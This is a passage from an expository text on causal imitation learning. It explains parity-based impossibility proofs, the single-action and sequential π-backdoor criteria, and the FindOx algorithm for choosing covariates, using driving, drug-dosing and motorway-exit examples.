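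X ↔ Z1 ↔ Z2 ↔ … ↔ Zn ↔ Y.

The construction has four steps:

1. Keep this path, the arrow from X to Y and, for each collider, one chain of arrows that leads to Y. Choose the chains so that no variable has more than one outgoing arrow. They then form a tree that ends in Y.
2. Put an independent fair bit on each two-headed arrow, from U0 between X and Z1 to Un between Zn and Y.
3. Make each variable the parity of its inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, this is exclusive-or.
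4. Make every variable outside this structure an independent coin flip. The diagram allows this, since its arrows only permit influences.

Each hidden bit feeds the two variables at the ends of its arrow. Each of those variables either is Y or has exactly one route to Y, so the bit reaches Y twice and cancels out. Y is therefore always 0 while the expert acts.

No imitator can achieve this. Suppose all the hidden bits on the path flip at once. Every covariate in the tree is the parity of an even number of hidden bits, so none of them changes, and the policy chooses each action with the same probability as before. But Y flips, because it receives Un directly and none of its other inputs has changed. The original and flipped bits are equally likely, so Y is 0 exactly half the time under any policy. The expert avoids this because its action depends on an odd number of hidden bits, so the action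 flips too and the two changes to Y cancel.

Parity suits the proof because a single unknown fair bit makes the result completely unpredictable, however many other inputs are known. If Y were instead a majority vote among its inputs, an imitator that knew most of them could usually predict the result and would lose much less. Shpitser and Pearl also use parity functions and fair coins to prove that certain causal effects are not identifiable. *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection* (2024) also constructs models that count hidden bits twice, for data from selected samples.

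### From any diagram to the simple kind

Most diagrams contain variables that the policy cannot use. Latent projection, which Zhang and colleagues take from Jin Tian's 2002 doctoral thesis, removes them, leaving only X, Y and the covariates. The projected diagram has an arrow from A to B if a chain of arrows leads from A to B through removed variables only. It has a two-headed arrow between A and B if a removed variable or background input influences both through removed variables only. The projection preserves d-separation among the remaining variables, so if the test fails on the original diagram, it also fails on the projected one.

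In the tail-light diagram, the projection removes L and turns X ← L → Y into X ↔ Y. The parity construction then gives X = U and Y = X ⊕ U, with Z as an unrelated coin flip. Setting L = U, X = L and Y = X ⊕ L converts this into a model of the original diagram, with the tail light as the hidden bit. Zhang and colleagues show that for every model of a projected diagram, some model of the original diagram gives the expert the same reward distribution and every policy the same result.

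The projection also removes variables that are in the records but take their values too late for the imitator to use. Kumor and colleagues give an example in which X = U, Z = U and Y = X ⊕ Z, and Z takes its value only after the action. X and Z always agree in the records, but the imitator has to act without seeing Z, so it can only guess. Removing Z leaves X ↔ Y, and the test fails. Kumor and colleagues also use adversarial models like this one to prove impossibility for sequences of decisions.

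### What the theorem does not say

The theorem denies a guarantee across all compatible models, but an imitator may still do well in many of them.

Suppose that a driver again observes a hidden bit and sets X = U, but U is now 1 nine times out of ten. The reward is 1 when X = U, so the driver always earns it. The imitator has no covariates. If it always picks 1, it earns 0.9. If it clones the driver, it picks 1 nine times out of ten without knowing U and earns

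0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A policy that picks 1 with probability q earns 0.1 + 0.8q, so no policy reaches the driver's reward of 1. The best policy always picks 1 and earns 0.9, and it would come closer to 1 if U were more predictable. If U were 1 in 99 cases out of 100, always picking 1 would earn 0.99 and the clone would earn about 0.98. The test fails in both cases because the diagram is the same.

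The size of the loss also depends on the reward function, which neither the diagram nor the records specify. All four reward rules below fit the same diagram and leave the records unchanged.

| The reward is 1 when | Expert | Always picks 1 | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = U | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| X = 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| U = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X ≠ U | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The clone does worse than the expert under the first rule, matches the expert exactly under the second and third, and does better under the last. If we assume that the expert performs well, we can dismiss the last rule, but the first three remain.

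The impossibility also holds under the looser standard of Bareinboim and colleagues, which accepts any policy that does at least as well as the expert. Under the first rule, the expert already earns the maximum, so no policy can do better. In the parity construction, if a "not" makes the expert's constant reward 1, every policy falls short because it earns only 0.5.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe necessity in terms of cloning, saying that for any cloning policy, one can construct a compatible model in which that policy fails. For a single decision, the parity construction proves the stronger result that every policy in the policy space, cloned or not, fails in the same model.

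### Are the worst cases contrived?

One objection is that the models used in the proof are unrealistic. With ten colliders on the path, the proof may need a reward that depends on the parity of a dozen quantities, so that changing any one of them reverses the outcome. It is hard to think of a natural process, in driving, medicine or elsewhere, that works this way. If imitation fails badly only in such models, a developer might reasonably ignore them.

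Simulations with random models partly support the objection. In Kumor and colleagues' simulations of a two-action diagram that fails their test, the clone's expected reward differed from the expert's by only 0.19 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random models of a single-action diagram that fails. The clone's reward distribution differed from the expert's by an average of 0.0147, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.007 in average reward.

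However, a random model represents an expert poorly. When the probabilities are random, the recorded agent's response to the hidden variable is generally no better than any other, so a clone that lacks this response performs almost as well. A real expert responds to hidden information because doing so improves the outcome, and a clone without that information falls further short the more skilfully the expert uses it.

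The simplest counterexamples are also less strange than the word "parity" suggests. With one hidden bit, exclusive-or just means that the right action depends on a fact the imitator cannot observe. For example, a driver should brake exactly when the car in front is braking. Imitation also fails when the driver's observations and the reward are noisy. Suppose U is a fair bit, the driver misreads it one time in ten, and chance reverses the reward one time in ten. The driver then earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while every policy without access to U still earns 0.5. The objection is much stronger against long paths with many colliders, where the proof needs a delicate balance among many variables.

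Sometimes an opponent deliberately chooses the worst case. Kumor and colleagues point out that their results also apply to impersonation, where an impostor tries to convince a target that it is a known party. Suppose the known party and the target share a secret bit U, the known party sends X = U, and the target checks whether X equals U. This is the one-bit counterexample again, but here its strange reward function is a sensible security measure. An impostor who has never seen U passes half the time, and with twenty independent secret bits it passes about once in a million attempts.

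The main reply is that the imitator cannot learn from the records which model it is in. The four reward rules in the table produce identical footage, so the footage gives no reason to favour the harmless ones. This kind of ambiguity also arises without parity functions. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true model there is another, built from neural networks, that fits the same observations but behaves differently under intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem to the same effect. These results do not show that the alternative models differ by much, and *The Causal-Neural Connection* adds that a causal diagram can narrow the disagreement. They therefore support the claim that the records are ambiguous, but not that the ambiguity is typically dangerous.

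A developer may still have good reasons to think that a hidden factor matters little. If engineers know that the tail light adds almost nothing to what the car's radar detects, for example, it would be reasonable to use the clone despite the failed test. But the developer would be relying on knowledge about tail lights, which no amount of agreement between the clone and the footage could replace.

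### Why more footage doesn't help and what could

More data reduce sampling error, but the ambiguity remains even when the observational distribution is known exactly. For the driver who picks X = 1 nine times out of ten, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 0.03 with 100 recorded decisions and 0.0003 with a million. The estimate approaches 0.9, but the correct value is the same under all four reward rules.

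Adding the rewards to the footage may not help either. In the example from Bareinboim and colleagues with X = not-U and Y = X ⊕ U, the recorded reward is always 1, whichever action the driver takes. Someone who ignores the confounder will conclude that both actions always succeed. Bareinboim and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning that ignores the confounder rates any policy as equal to the expert's. It could return the policy that always picks 1, which earns only half as much as the expert's.

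In some diagrams, a developer can calculate what each policy would earn from recorded rewards. Zhang and colleagues give the example X → W → Y with X ↔ Y, where W is recorded. If Y is recorded too, the effect of X on Y is identifiable by Pearl's front-door criterion. But in the model X = U, W = X and Y = U ⊕ not-W, where U is a fair bit, the expert always earns 1 and every policy earns 0.5. The developer could learn from the recorded rewards that imitation fails, but would still have no policy that succeeds.

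Experiments avoid the confounding because the imitator's choices do not depend on the hidden variable. They would settle the two-model example at the start of this section, in which one driver earns the reward only when X and U are both 1 and the other only when both are 0. Trying each action would soon show which one ever earns the reward, and always picking that action matches the expert. In the first row of the table, though, experiments would only confirm that always picking 1 earns 0.9. Experiments can identify the best available policy, but they cannot give the imitator the information a better one would need.

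That requires another sensor, which, like the side camera in the horn example, need not detect what the expert perceived. In the smallest case with a covariate, the expert responds to U1, the tail light. An imitator that observes Z and U2, the ice, can compute Z ⊕ U2 = U1 and take the right action every time. The set {Z, U2} is admissible, so an ice sensor works as well here as a view of the tail light. If Z were a different function, the imitator might be unable to recover U1, but cloning on {Z, U2} would still match the expert's reward distribution.

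A person can also serve as the sensor. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop where a manager decides whether to reorder stock, partly in response to a factor that the system does not record. Given the stock level and the manager's intended action, the system can work out the hidden factor. This manager has poor judgement, and the best policy is always to do the opposite of what the manager intends. That policy earns an average of 0.9 per period, more than any policy based on the stock level alone. With a competent expert, the system could simply carry out the intended action. However, the expert has to stay on the job, which imitation is often meant to make unnecessary.

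Extra assumptions can sometimes replace new measurements. For example, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* uses the earlier history of each recording as an instrument, a source of variation in the recorded inputs that is unrelated to the hidden noise. The observed probabilities can also rule out the models in which imitation would fail, even though the diagram allows them.

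## The backdoor test for a sequence of decisions

A trip involves many decisions, and each one affects the situation in which the next is made. An imitator that gets an early decision wrong will later face situations that the expert would have avoided, and copying the expert there may not help. But a later decision can also correct the mistake. Whether it is safe to imitate an early action therefore depends on how the imitator will choose the later ones, so testing each action separately is not enough.

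### A wrong lane and the right exit

Suppose a motorway has two exits, 0 and 1, and roadworks will close one of them. The driver has heard on the radio which exit, U, will stay open. U is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is missing from the records. The driver moves into the lane for that exit, so X1 = U. Then the barriers come into view and show which exit is open, so Z = U. The car is now in lane W = X1. The driver ignores the barriers and follows the lane, so X2 = W. The reward Y is 1 if the car takes the open exit, that is, if X2 = Z.

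The diagram, which comes from Kumor and colleagues, is

X1 ↔ Z, X1 → W → X2 → Y and Z → Y.

The driver always earns a reward of 1. The imitator has to choose a lane before it knows anything about U, so its clone of X1 picks a lane at random and is wrong half the time. Its final reward depends on which variables it uses to clone the choice of exit.

If the imitator uses Z, it learns that the driver always takes the exit the barriers leave open, so it does the same from either lane and earns 1. If it uses W, the variable the driver actually followed, it stays in its own randomly chosen lane and earns 0.5. In the footage, the lane reliably indicates the open exit because the driver chose the lane after listening to the radio, but it no longer does so when the imitator chooses at random.

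Using X1, Z and W together causes a different problem. The three variables always agree in the records but disagree whenever the imitator is in the wrong lane. P(x2|x1,z,w) is therefore undefined there, and a trained predictor's behaviour depends on details of its training. The imitator's overall reward is 1 if the predictor relies on the barriers and 0.5 if it relies on the lane.

More varied footage would point to the wrong answer. Suppose the driver mishears the radio one time in ten, picks the wrong lane, and then follows it as usual. The records now include cases where the lane and the barriers disagree, and the driver follows the lane in all of them. A clone that uses everything in the records learns to do the same.

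| Variables used to clone the choice of exit | Reward if the driver never mishears | Reward if the driver mishears one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Z (barriers) | 1 | 0.9 |
| W (lane) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1, Z and W | between 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| **Expert** | **1** | **0.9** |

The clone that uses Z matches the driver in both columns, even though half the time it crosses to the other exit at the last moment, which the driver never does. These crossings don't lower its reward because the diagram has no arrow from W to Y. If the reward also required the car to be in the correct lane, the driver who never mishears would still earn 1, while no imitator could earn more than 0.5 on average.

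### Pearl and Robins's test for plans

Pearl's backdoor criterion already had a version for several actions. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013; first published in 1995) shows when records of other people's decisions are enough to predict the effect of a plan. A plan here is a list of values, one for each action, fixed in advance.

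Their example concerns AIDS patients and bactrim, a drug that prevents a type of pneumonia. Doctors choose the first dose, X1, based partly on the patient's earlier pneumonia, U1, which is missing from the data. Z indicates whether the patient then has another episode. It depends on U1, X1 and the patient's underlying immune status, U2, which is also missing from the data. The doctors look at Z and X1 before they choose the second dose, X2. Survival, Y, depends on both doses and on U2. The pneumonia is treatable and has no direct effect on survival.

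An analyst wants to know how many patients would survive if everyone received doses x1 and x2. The covariate Z confounds the second dose's effect on survival, so the analyst should adjust for it. But the first dose also affects Z, so comparing only patients with the same Z would distort the estimate of the first dose's effect.

Pearl and Robins solve this by giving each action its own covariates. For every action Xk, the analyst needs a set Zk of recorded variables that are not effects of Xk, such that

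X1, …, Xk−1 and Z1, …, Zk together d-separate Xk from Y

in the diagram without the arrows that leave Xk and without the arrows into the later actions. The arrows into later actions disappear because the plan fixes those actions in advance.

In the bactrim example, the first dose needs no covariates. Its only remaining path to survival is X1 ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y, which the collider Z blocks. For the second dose, Z blocks X2 ← Z ← U2 → Y. Conditioning on Z opens the collider on X2 ← X1 ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y, but X1 blocks this path. The effect of the plan is therefore

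P(y|do(x1),do(x2)) = Σ_z P(y|x1,z,x2) · P(z|x1).

This formula weights the survival rate for each value of Z by how common that value is among patients with first dose x1. The records must contain the outcome and every combination of values that appears in the formula. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) later gave a method for plans whose actions depend on earlier observations. That method also expresses the probability of the outcome in terms of the recorded distribution.

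### A plan one can evaluate but not imitate

For a single action, the backdoor criterion needed little change to become a test of imitability. One might expect the same of Pearl and Robins's version, but Kumor and colleagues give a counterexample. Let U1 and U2 be independent fair bits, and let

X1 = U1

Z = U1 ⊕ U2

X2 = Z

Y = not (X1 ⊕ X2 ⊕ U2).

The diagram is the bactrim diagram without the arrows from X1 to Z and X2. The same covariates, none for X1 and Z for X2, satisfy Pearl and Robins's criterion.

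When the expert acts, U1 and U2 each enter Y twice and cancel, so the expert always earns 1. When the imitator acts, X1 no longer depends on U1. The reward is then 1 if the two actions agree and U2 = 0, or if they differ and U2 = 1.

| Z | U1 | U2 | Expert's X1 | Expert's X2 | Expert's Y | Y if the imitator's actions agree | Y if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
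| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each value of Z has two equally likely rows, which require opposite behaviour. Every policy therefore averages 0.5, even if its second action depends on both Z and X1. An arrow only permits an influence, so the model also fits the full bactrim diagram, and imitability fails there too. No method could use records without survival data to learn a prescribing policy that is certain to match the doctors.

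When Pearl and Robins's criterion holds, we could work out what each fixed plan achieves if outcomes were recorded. In this model, every fixed plan earns 0.5, and knowing that doesn't help an imitator match the expert.

The criterion also does not account for a path that matters for imitation. The test for X1 removes the arrow from Z to X2, which is right for a plan that fixes X2 in advance. But an imitator that clones X2 from Z still responds to Z, so the path X1 ← U1 → Z → X2 → Y stays open. The imitator's two actions therefore lack the coordination that U1 gives the expert's. If the imitator ignored Z when choosing X2, this path would be closed, but X2 ← Z ← U2 → Y would be open and the clone of X2 would be wrong.

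In a technical report version of the paper, Kumor and colleagues add that the imitator could safely take over X2 if the expert keeps control of X1. The clone X2 = Z then does exactly what the expert would have done.

### The sequential π-backdoor criterion

Kumor and colleagues therefore test each action in a diagram that already includes the imitator's later behaviour. For every action Xi, choose a set Zi of recorded variables that the imitator sees before it takes that action. Then construct the manipulated diagram Gi from the original diagram G in two steps:

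1. Delete all arrows into the later actions Xi+1, …, Xn.
2. For each later action Xj, draw an arrow from every variable in Zj to Xj.

No actions follow the last one, so Gn is just G. The sets satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion if every action Xi passes in at least one of two ways:

- Zi d-separates Xi from Y in Gi without the arrows that leave Xi.
- Xi is not an ancestor of Y in Gi, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from Xi to Y.

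If all actions pass, the policy that clones each one from its own covariates, πi(xi|zi) = P(xi|zi), reproduces the expert's reward distribution.

The d-separation condition is the single-action test applied to a different diagram. The ancestor condition allows for mistakes, since an action that fails the d-separation test can still be harmless if the imitator's later choices keep it from affecting the reward.

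The motorway example passes the test with no covariates for X1 (the choice of lane) and {Z} for X2 (the choice of exit). X2 passes because Z blocks its only backdoor path, X2 ← W ← X1 ↔ Z → Y. The test for X1 uses a graph in which Z → X2 replaces the arrow W → X2. In that graph, X1 affects only W, so it passes because it is not an ancestor of Y. Any rule for choosing the lane would therefore work, including always picking lane 0.

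If the covariate set for X2 is {W} instead, X2 still passes, because W blocks the same backdoor path. But when we test X1, the chain X1 → W → X2 → Y remains, and the imitator has no covariate that could block X1 ↔ Z → Y, so X1 fails both conditions. X1 also fails if X2 uses {Z, W}, although that set is admissible for X2 considered alone. Kumor and colleagues note that {Z} is the only choice for X2 that works here.

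In the counterexample with U1 and U2, no choice of covariates passes the test. X2 needs Z to block its backdoor path, but X1 then fails because of the path through Z and X2. X1 also cannot pass as a non-ancestor of the reward, because it affects the reward directly.

In Pearl and Robins's criterion, the covariates chosen for earlier actions enter the conditions for later ones, whereas in the sequential π-backdoor criterion, the covariates chosen for later actions determine the diagram in which one tests the earlier ones. This dependence makes it harder to find a combination of covariates that passes, but Kumor and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the search. They also prove that imitability fails if no combination passes.

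Ordinary cloning from the expert's own inputs is still a special case. Suppose that no two-headed arrow points into any action and the imitator sees all the parents of each action. If it uses exactly these parents as covariates, the manipulated diagrams are identical to the original, and each action passes the backdoor test for the same reason as a single decision does. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem by writing the reward of a policy as a weighted average over recorded histories. Each weight is a product of ratios, one per action, of the policy's probability of the action to the expert's, so every ratio is 1 for the clone.

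They illustrate this with two successive treatments. A patient receives treatment i if 3Si + Ui is positive, where Si is the patient's recorded state and Ui is independent random noise. The clone treats patients in state s with the same probability, 1/(1 + e^(−3s)), so giving it control changes nothing. In the motorway example, the radio report confounds the choice of lane with the barriers, so the theorem does not apply and cloning X2 from its only parent, W, fails.

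### Why the criterion is sufficient

The proof hands the actions over to the imitator one at a time, starting with the last.

Xn is a single decision in the original diagram as long as the expert still controls everything before it. If Zn d-separates Xn from the reward Y, the result for one decision applies, and cloning Xn from Zn leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. If Xn does not affect Y, any rule for choosing Xn leaves that distribution unchanged.

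This produces a new model in which the imitator controls Xn and the expert controls the rest. Its causal diagram is Gn−1. In this model, Xn−1 is again a single decision by the expert, with no further expert decisions after it. If it passes in Gn−1, cloning it also preserves the distribution of Y. Repeating the step back to the first action gives

P(y) = P(y|do(πn)) = P(y|do(πn−1, πn)) = … = P(y|do(π1, …, πn)).

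To replace Xn−1, the single-decision result requires the probabilities P(xn−1|zn−1) in the new model, where the rule for Xn has changed, but the records come from the original model. Xn−1 and its covariates take their values before Xn, so changing the rule for Xn cannot affect them, and the probabilities are the same in both models. The imitator can therefore estimate every rule from the original records.

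This argument would fail if the imitator took over the decisions from first to last. Once it had taken over X1, the later variables might have a different distribution from the one in the records. In the motorway example, the lane would no longer match the barriers, and the footage would no longer show the situation in which the imitator has to choose an exit.

The same procedure shows when a bad choice of covariates matters. If the imitator chooses only the exit and the driver still chooses the lane, the clones based on Z and on W both earn 1. If the imitator also chooses the lane, the clone based on Z still earns 1, but the one based on W earns 0.5. A developer who tested the cloned exit rules with a human choosing the lanes would not see this difference.

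### When only one of the two criteria holds

Bareinboim and colleagues call the sequential π-backdoor criterion the imitation backdoor condition. They compare it with the older sequential backdoor criterion, first giving X1 no inputs and X2 the input Z, which works on the motorway. The imitation backdoor condition holds because the lane no longer matters once X2 depends on Z. The sequential backdoor criterion fails because nothing blocks the path X1 ↔ Z → Y.

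Part of this difference comes from timing. Pearl and Robins's analyst has complete records, so can use any covariate that is not an effect of the action, even one whose value was set after the action. The motorway example passes their test with {Z} as the covariate set for X1. The imitator cannot use Z this way because it must choose a lane before the barriers come into view.

For the reverse case, Bareinboim and colleagues give X1 the input Z and X2 the input W, so that the older criterion holds but the imitation criterion fails. This requires a richer diagram than the motorway's, where these inputs would pass if Z were visible early enough. Their argument relies on a backdoor path X2 ← … → W ← Z → Y with a collider at W. The motorway diagram lacks this path because only X1 affects W. Adding an arrow from Z to W and an unobserved confounder of W and X2 creates it.

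The icy highway from the single-action test shows the effect of a collider. Let Z be the ice, now recorded, and let the collider W be the braking of the car on the left, which responds to both the ice and the unrecorded tail light. The driver's second action, X2, is to brake when the tail light is on, and the first action, X1, has no effect. As before, cloning X2 from W earns 2/3, compared with the driver's 0.75. The older criterion's condition for X2 uses the whole history (X1, Z and W), so Z blocks the path through W. The imitator's rule for X2 uses only W, which leaves that path open.

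This failure rules out only one choice of inputs. If the imitator ignores W and clones the second action from Z, it matches the driver. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with their own example, in which the policy P(x1), P(x2|z) succeeds when X1 may use Z and X2 may use both Z and W. The counterexample with U1 and U2 is more serious because every choice of inputs fails.

### When the information arrives

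The answer depends on when the barriers come into view, but the motorway diagram does not determine this, because no one-way arrow connects Z with either action or with the lane W.

| The imitator sees Z | Covariates that pass | Best guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| before choosing a lane | {Z} for X1, {W} for X2 | matches the expert |
| after the lane, before the exit | none for X1, {Z} for X2 | matches the expert |
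| only after taking the exit | no choice passes | no guarantee |

If the barriers are visible from the start, the imitator can choose the correct lane and follow it, as the driver does. Each action then passes the single-action test by itself.

If they become visible only after the car has taken an exit, the imitator never has any information about U, and every policy earns 0.5. The test fails because X2 has to use X1 or W to block its own backdoor path, but then the lane continues to influence the exit, and nothing available can block X1 ↔ Z → Y. The footage could be identical in all three cases, so a developer needs to know the order of events during the drive as well as which variables the files contain.

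The imitator can fail even when it sees Z before the last action. Kumor and colleagues describe a model in which X1 and Z both equal a hidden fair bit U1. Two other hidden fair bits are numbered 0 and 1. W equals the bit whose number is Z, and the expert copies it, so X2 = W. The reward is 1 if X2 equals the bit whose number is X1. Because the expert's X1 always equals Z, the expert always earns 1.

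An imitator that sees Z first can do the same. If it sees Z only after choosing X1, it has to guess a number for X1. Half the time it guesses correctly and can then copy W, but otherwise W shows the wrong bit and the imitator has to guess X2 as well. The best possible average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Learning later that the first guess was wrong doesn't help, because the reward depends directly on X1, whereas the wrong lane in the motorway example was harmless only because the reward did not depend on it.

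Kumor and colleagues also simulated a self-correcting case in which Z arrives between the two actions. They drew 10,000 random models that fit the diagram. With the covariates from the sequential criterion, the clone's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04 per cent, about what sampling error would produce. The difference was 0.27 per cent when cloning from the expert's observed inputs and 0.26 per cent when cloning from everything available. Applying the single-action test to each action separately led to the wrong conclusion that imitation was impossible.

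These gaps are again small, as expected from random models. For a second simulation, Kumor and colleagues designed a model in which the choice of covariates matters and combined it with data from real highway traffic. Neural networks came close to the expert's reward when they used the covariates from the sequential criterion, but not when they used the expert's observed inputs or every available variable.

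## Finding the covariates for a sequence and proving the test complete

In the motorway example, if the driver still chose the lane, the barriers, the lane and the earlier choice of lane would each work as covariates for the exit. But when the imitator chooses both the lane and the exit, only the barriers work. A developer who looked at the exit alone would have no reason to prefer the barriers.

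Fast algorithms can find an admissible set for one action in a fixed diagram. In a sequence, however, the diagram for an early action depends on the covariates chosen for later ones. Kumor and colleagues describe an exhaustive search in their technical report but dismiss it as impractical. The search lists every admissible set for the last action, draws the manipulated diagram for each, lists the admissible sets for the action before it, and so on. Five actions with ten possible covariates each allow 2^50 combinations, about a million billion.

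Bareinboim and colleagues suggest running a standard algorithm on one action at a time, from the last to the first. In the motorway example, this works only if the algorithm happens to return the barriers for the exit, or if it can go back and try another set for the exit when the choice of lane fails.

The shortcut for a single decision doesn't help either. A lemma in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* shows that, for one decision, it is enough to check the set of all available ancestors of the reward. For the exit, this set contains the barriers, the lane and the choice of lane. The set passes the test for the exit, but with this set the choice of lane still influences the reward, so the choice of lane fails the test.

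Kumor and colleagues instead choose covariates for later actions so that as few earlier variables as possible still affect the reward. If the imitator bases the exit on the lane W, both W and the choice of lane X1 still matter. If it bases the exit on X1, W no longer matters. If it uses the barriers Z, neither matters, so Z is the best choice. Their algorithm, FindOx, applies this idea to any diagram using two concepts from the theory of causal diagrams.

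### Confounded components and Markov boundaries

Both concepts are easier to follow once latent projection has removed every unrecorded variable except the reward, so that hidden causes appear only as two-headed arrows.

A confounded component is a group of variables connected by two-headed arrows, directly or through other members of the group. Every variable belongs to exactly one component, and a variable without two-headed arrows forms a component by itself. In the motorway example, X1 and Z form one component because the radio report links them, while W, X2 and Y each form their own.

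Members of a component remain dependent even after conditioning on every other variable. In X1 ↔ A ↔ B, for example, A is a collider, so conditioning on it makes X1 and B dependent. An imitator that uses one member of a component as a covariate may therefore have to account for the other members too.

The Markov boundary of a group of variables is the smallest set of other variables that makes the group independent of everything else. The procedure for finding it starts with the group and its children, adds the other members of their confounded components, adds the parents of all these variables, and then removes the group itself.

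For a single action X, one first deletes every variable that is not an ancestor of the reward, along with the arrows leaving X. The boundary of X is then the other members of X's component and the parents of the whole component. According to Kumor and colleagues, if X has any admissible set, this boundary is also admissible, and the imitator can observe all of it in time to act.

Three earlier examples show how this works:

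- The driver who responds to an unrecorded fog warning has the boundary {fog}, which leaves out visibility.
- On the icy highway, the braking W of the car on the left does not affect the reward, so it disappears in the first step. The boundary is empty, and the clone correctly ignores W.
- If that car also gets in the way when it brakes, W stays in the diagram and X ↔ W ↔ Y is a single component. The boundary then contains the reward itself, which no imitator can see before it acts, so no admissible set exists.

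For the motorway exit, the boundary is {W}, the lane. This is the driver's own input and the smallest natural choice, but it leads to the dead end described above. FindOx avoids this by finding the boundary of a larger group, which includes earlier variables that the later actions can make irrelevant.

### How FindOx works

Kumor and colleagues call this larger group O^X. It contains the actions that the imitator can take over and the variables that no longer affect the reward once it has done so. FindOx needs the diagram and the order in which the variables take their values, and it proceeds as follows:

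1. Delete every variable that is not the reward or one of its ancestors, and start with O^X empty.
2. Go through the remaining variables from last to first.
3. If all children of a variable are already in O^X, find the earliest action at which the imitator deals with any of those children. Add the variable if it passes a validity check for that action.
4. If an action has a child outside O^X, add the action if it passes the validity check for itself.
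5. Repeat the pass until it adds nothing new.

The validity check uses only the members of the variable's confounded component that are not already in O^X. The variable passes if conditioning on those that the imitator sees before the relevant action d-separates the variable from those that the imitator does not see in time. A variable that is alone in its component always passes.

The check is needed because a variable may carry information from hidden causes to the expert's later action. The imitator can do without the variable if it can get the relevant information from other members of the component before it acts. If one of those members is observed too late, or is the reward itself, the imitator may have no replacement for the variable.

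On the motorway, the order of events is X1, Z, W, X2, Y. The first pass gives the following results.

| Variable | Child | Rest of its component | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, reward | none | none | stays out, since it is not an action |
| X2, exit | Y | none | enters as an action |
| W, lane | X2 | none | enters, dealt with at X2 |
| Z, barriers | Y | X1 | stays out, since Y is outside and Z is not an action |
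| X1, choice of lane | W | Z | enters, dealt with at X2, because the imitator sees Z before X2 |

A second pass adds nothing, so O^X = {X1, W, X2}. Both actions are in the set, so imitation is possible.

To find the covariates, we delete the arrows leaving the actions and find the Markov boundary of O^X. The component of X1 contributes Z, and the only other parent, W, is already in O^X, so the boundary is {Z}. We also need the boundary actions, which are the actions in O^X with a child outside it. X2 is one because it affects the reward directly, but X1 is not, because its only child is W. Each action's covariates are the Markov boundary members and boundary actions that come before it. This gives X1 no covariates and X2 the set {Z}, the combination that worked earlier.

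The order of events matters at the last line of the table. If the barriers became visible only after the exit, the imitator could not see Z before X2, and X1 would stay out of O^X. If the barriers were visible before the choice of lane, O^X would be the same, but both actions would receive {Z}. The choice of lane doesn't need Z, because any lane works once the exit depends on the barriers. FindOx finds a valid combination when one exists, but not always the smallest.

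### A case that needs a second pass

In the motorway example, the second pass changed nothing and no action needed an earlier action as a covariate. A slightly larger example shows why the algorithm makes a second pass and allows earlier actions as covariates.

Let U1 and U2 be hidden fair bits, and let three recorded variables be A = U1, B = U1 ⊕ U2 and D = U2. The expert sets X1 = A and X2 = B. The reward may depend on X1, X2 and D in any way. The variables occur in the order B, A, X1, D, X2, so D becomes known between the two actions. The graph's two-headed arrows are A ↔ B and B ↔ D.

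In the first pass, X2 and X1 enter O^X, and D stays out because it affects the reward directly. A fails its check for X1 because the imitator has seen B but not D by then, and conditioning on B connects A with D. B passes its check for X2 because the imitator has seen both A and D by then. In the second pass, B is already in O^X, so the check no longer conditions on it. This closes the path between A and D, and A enters O^X too.

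The Markov boundary of O^X is {D}, and both actions are boundary actions. X1 therefore gets no covariates, while X2 gets D and X1. In the records, the expert's second action always equals X1 ⊕ D. The imitator picks X1 by a coin flip, waits for D, and sets X2 = X1 ⊕ D. It does not use A or B, but its two actions and D have the same joint distribution as under the expert, so the reward has the same distribution too. If the imitator chose X2 without using X1, its two actions would not be coordinated as the expert's are.

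A quite different solution, cloning X1 from A and X2 from B, would also work here, because A and B are the expert's own inputs and no two-headed arrow points into an action.

### What the output guarantees and how long it takes

Kumor and colleagues prove that valid covariates for the whole sequence exist if and only if O^X contains every action. If some actions are missing, the ones it does contain form the largest set that satisfies the criterion while the expert still performs the rest. In the two-action counterexample with X1 = U1 and Z = U1 ⊕ U2, FindOx returns only X2, the action that the imitator can safely take over.

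The running time is polynomial. Every pass except the last adds at least one variable, so a diagram with n variables needs at most n + 1 passes, with at most n checks in each. For 1,000 variables, this is about a million checks at worst. The amount of footage does not affect the running time, because FindOx does not use the recorded values.

A polynomial bound can still be large. A task with 1,000 time steps and 30 variables per step has a diagram with 30,000 nodes, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 900 million checks, each on a large diagram. The covariate sets can also become very large. Tagor and colleagues consider the exact criterion infeasible for tasks of this length and approximate it using a fixed window of recent steps.

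### When FindOx leaves an action out

The sequential criterion is complete only if imitation cannot be guaranteed when no covariates pass. This is harder to prove than for a single decision because one combination of covariates may fail while another succeeds, so a proof cannot start from just any failed combination. Kumor and colleagues instead start from the set FindOx returns, which is unique for each problem. If that set lacks an action, they construct a model in which one can tell from the reward that the imitator did not have information the expert had.

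Sometimes such a model is easy to find. When the barriers appear only after the exit, the original motorway model is enough, because no policy earns more than 0.5. What can go wrong is less obvious when the imitator learns the missing fact before its last action. The model with numbered bits in the previous section was an example. Kumor and colleagues point out that it also works with the roles of X1 and Z exchanged, and in this form it fits a slightly modified motorway.

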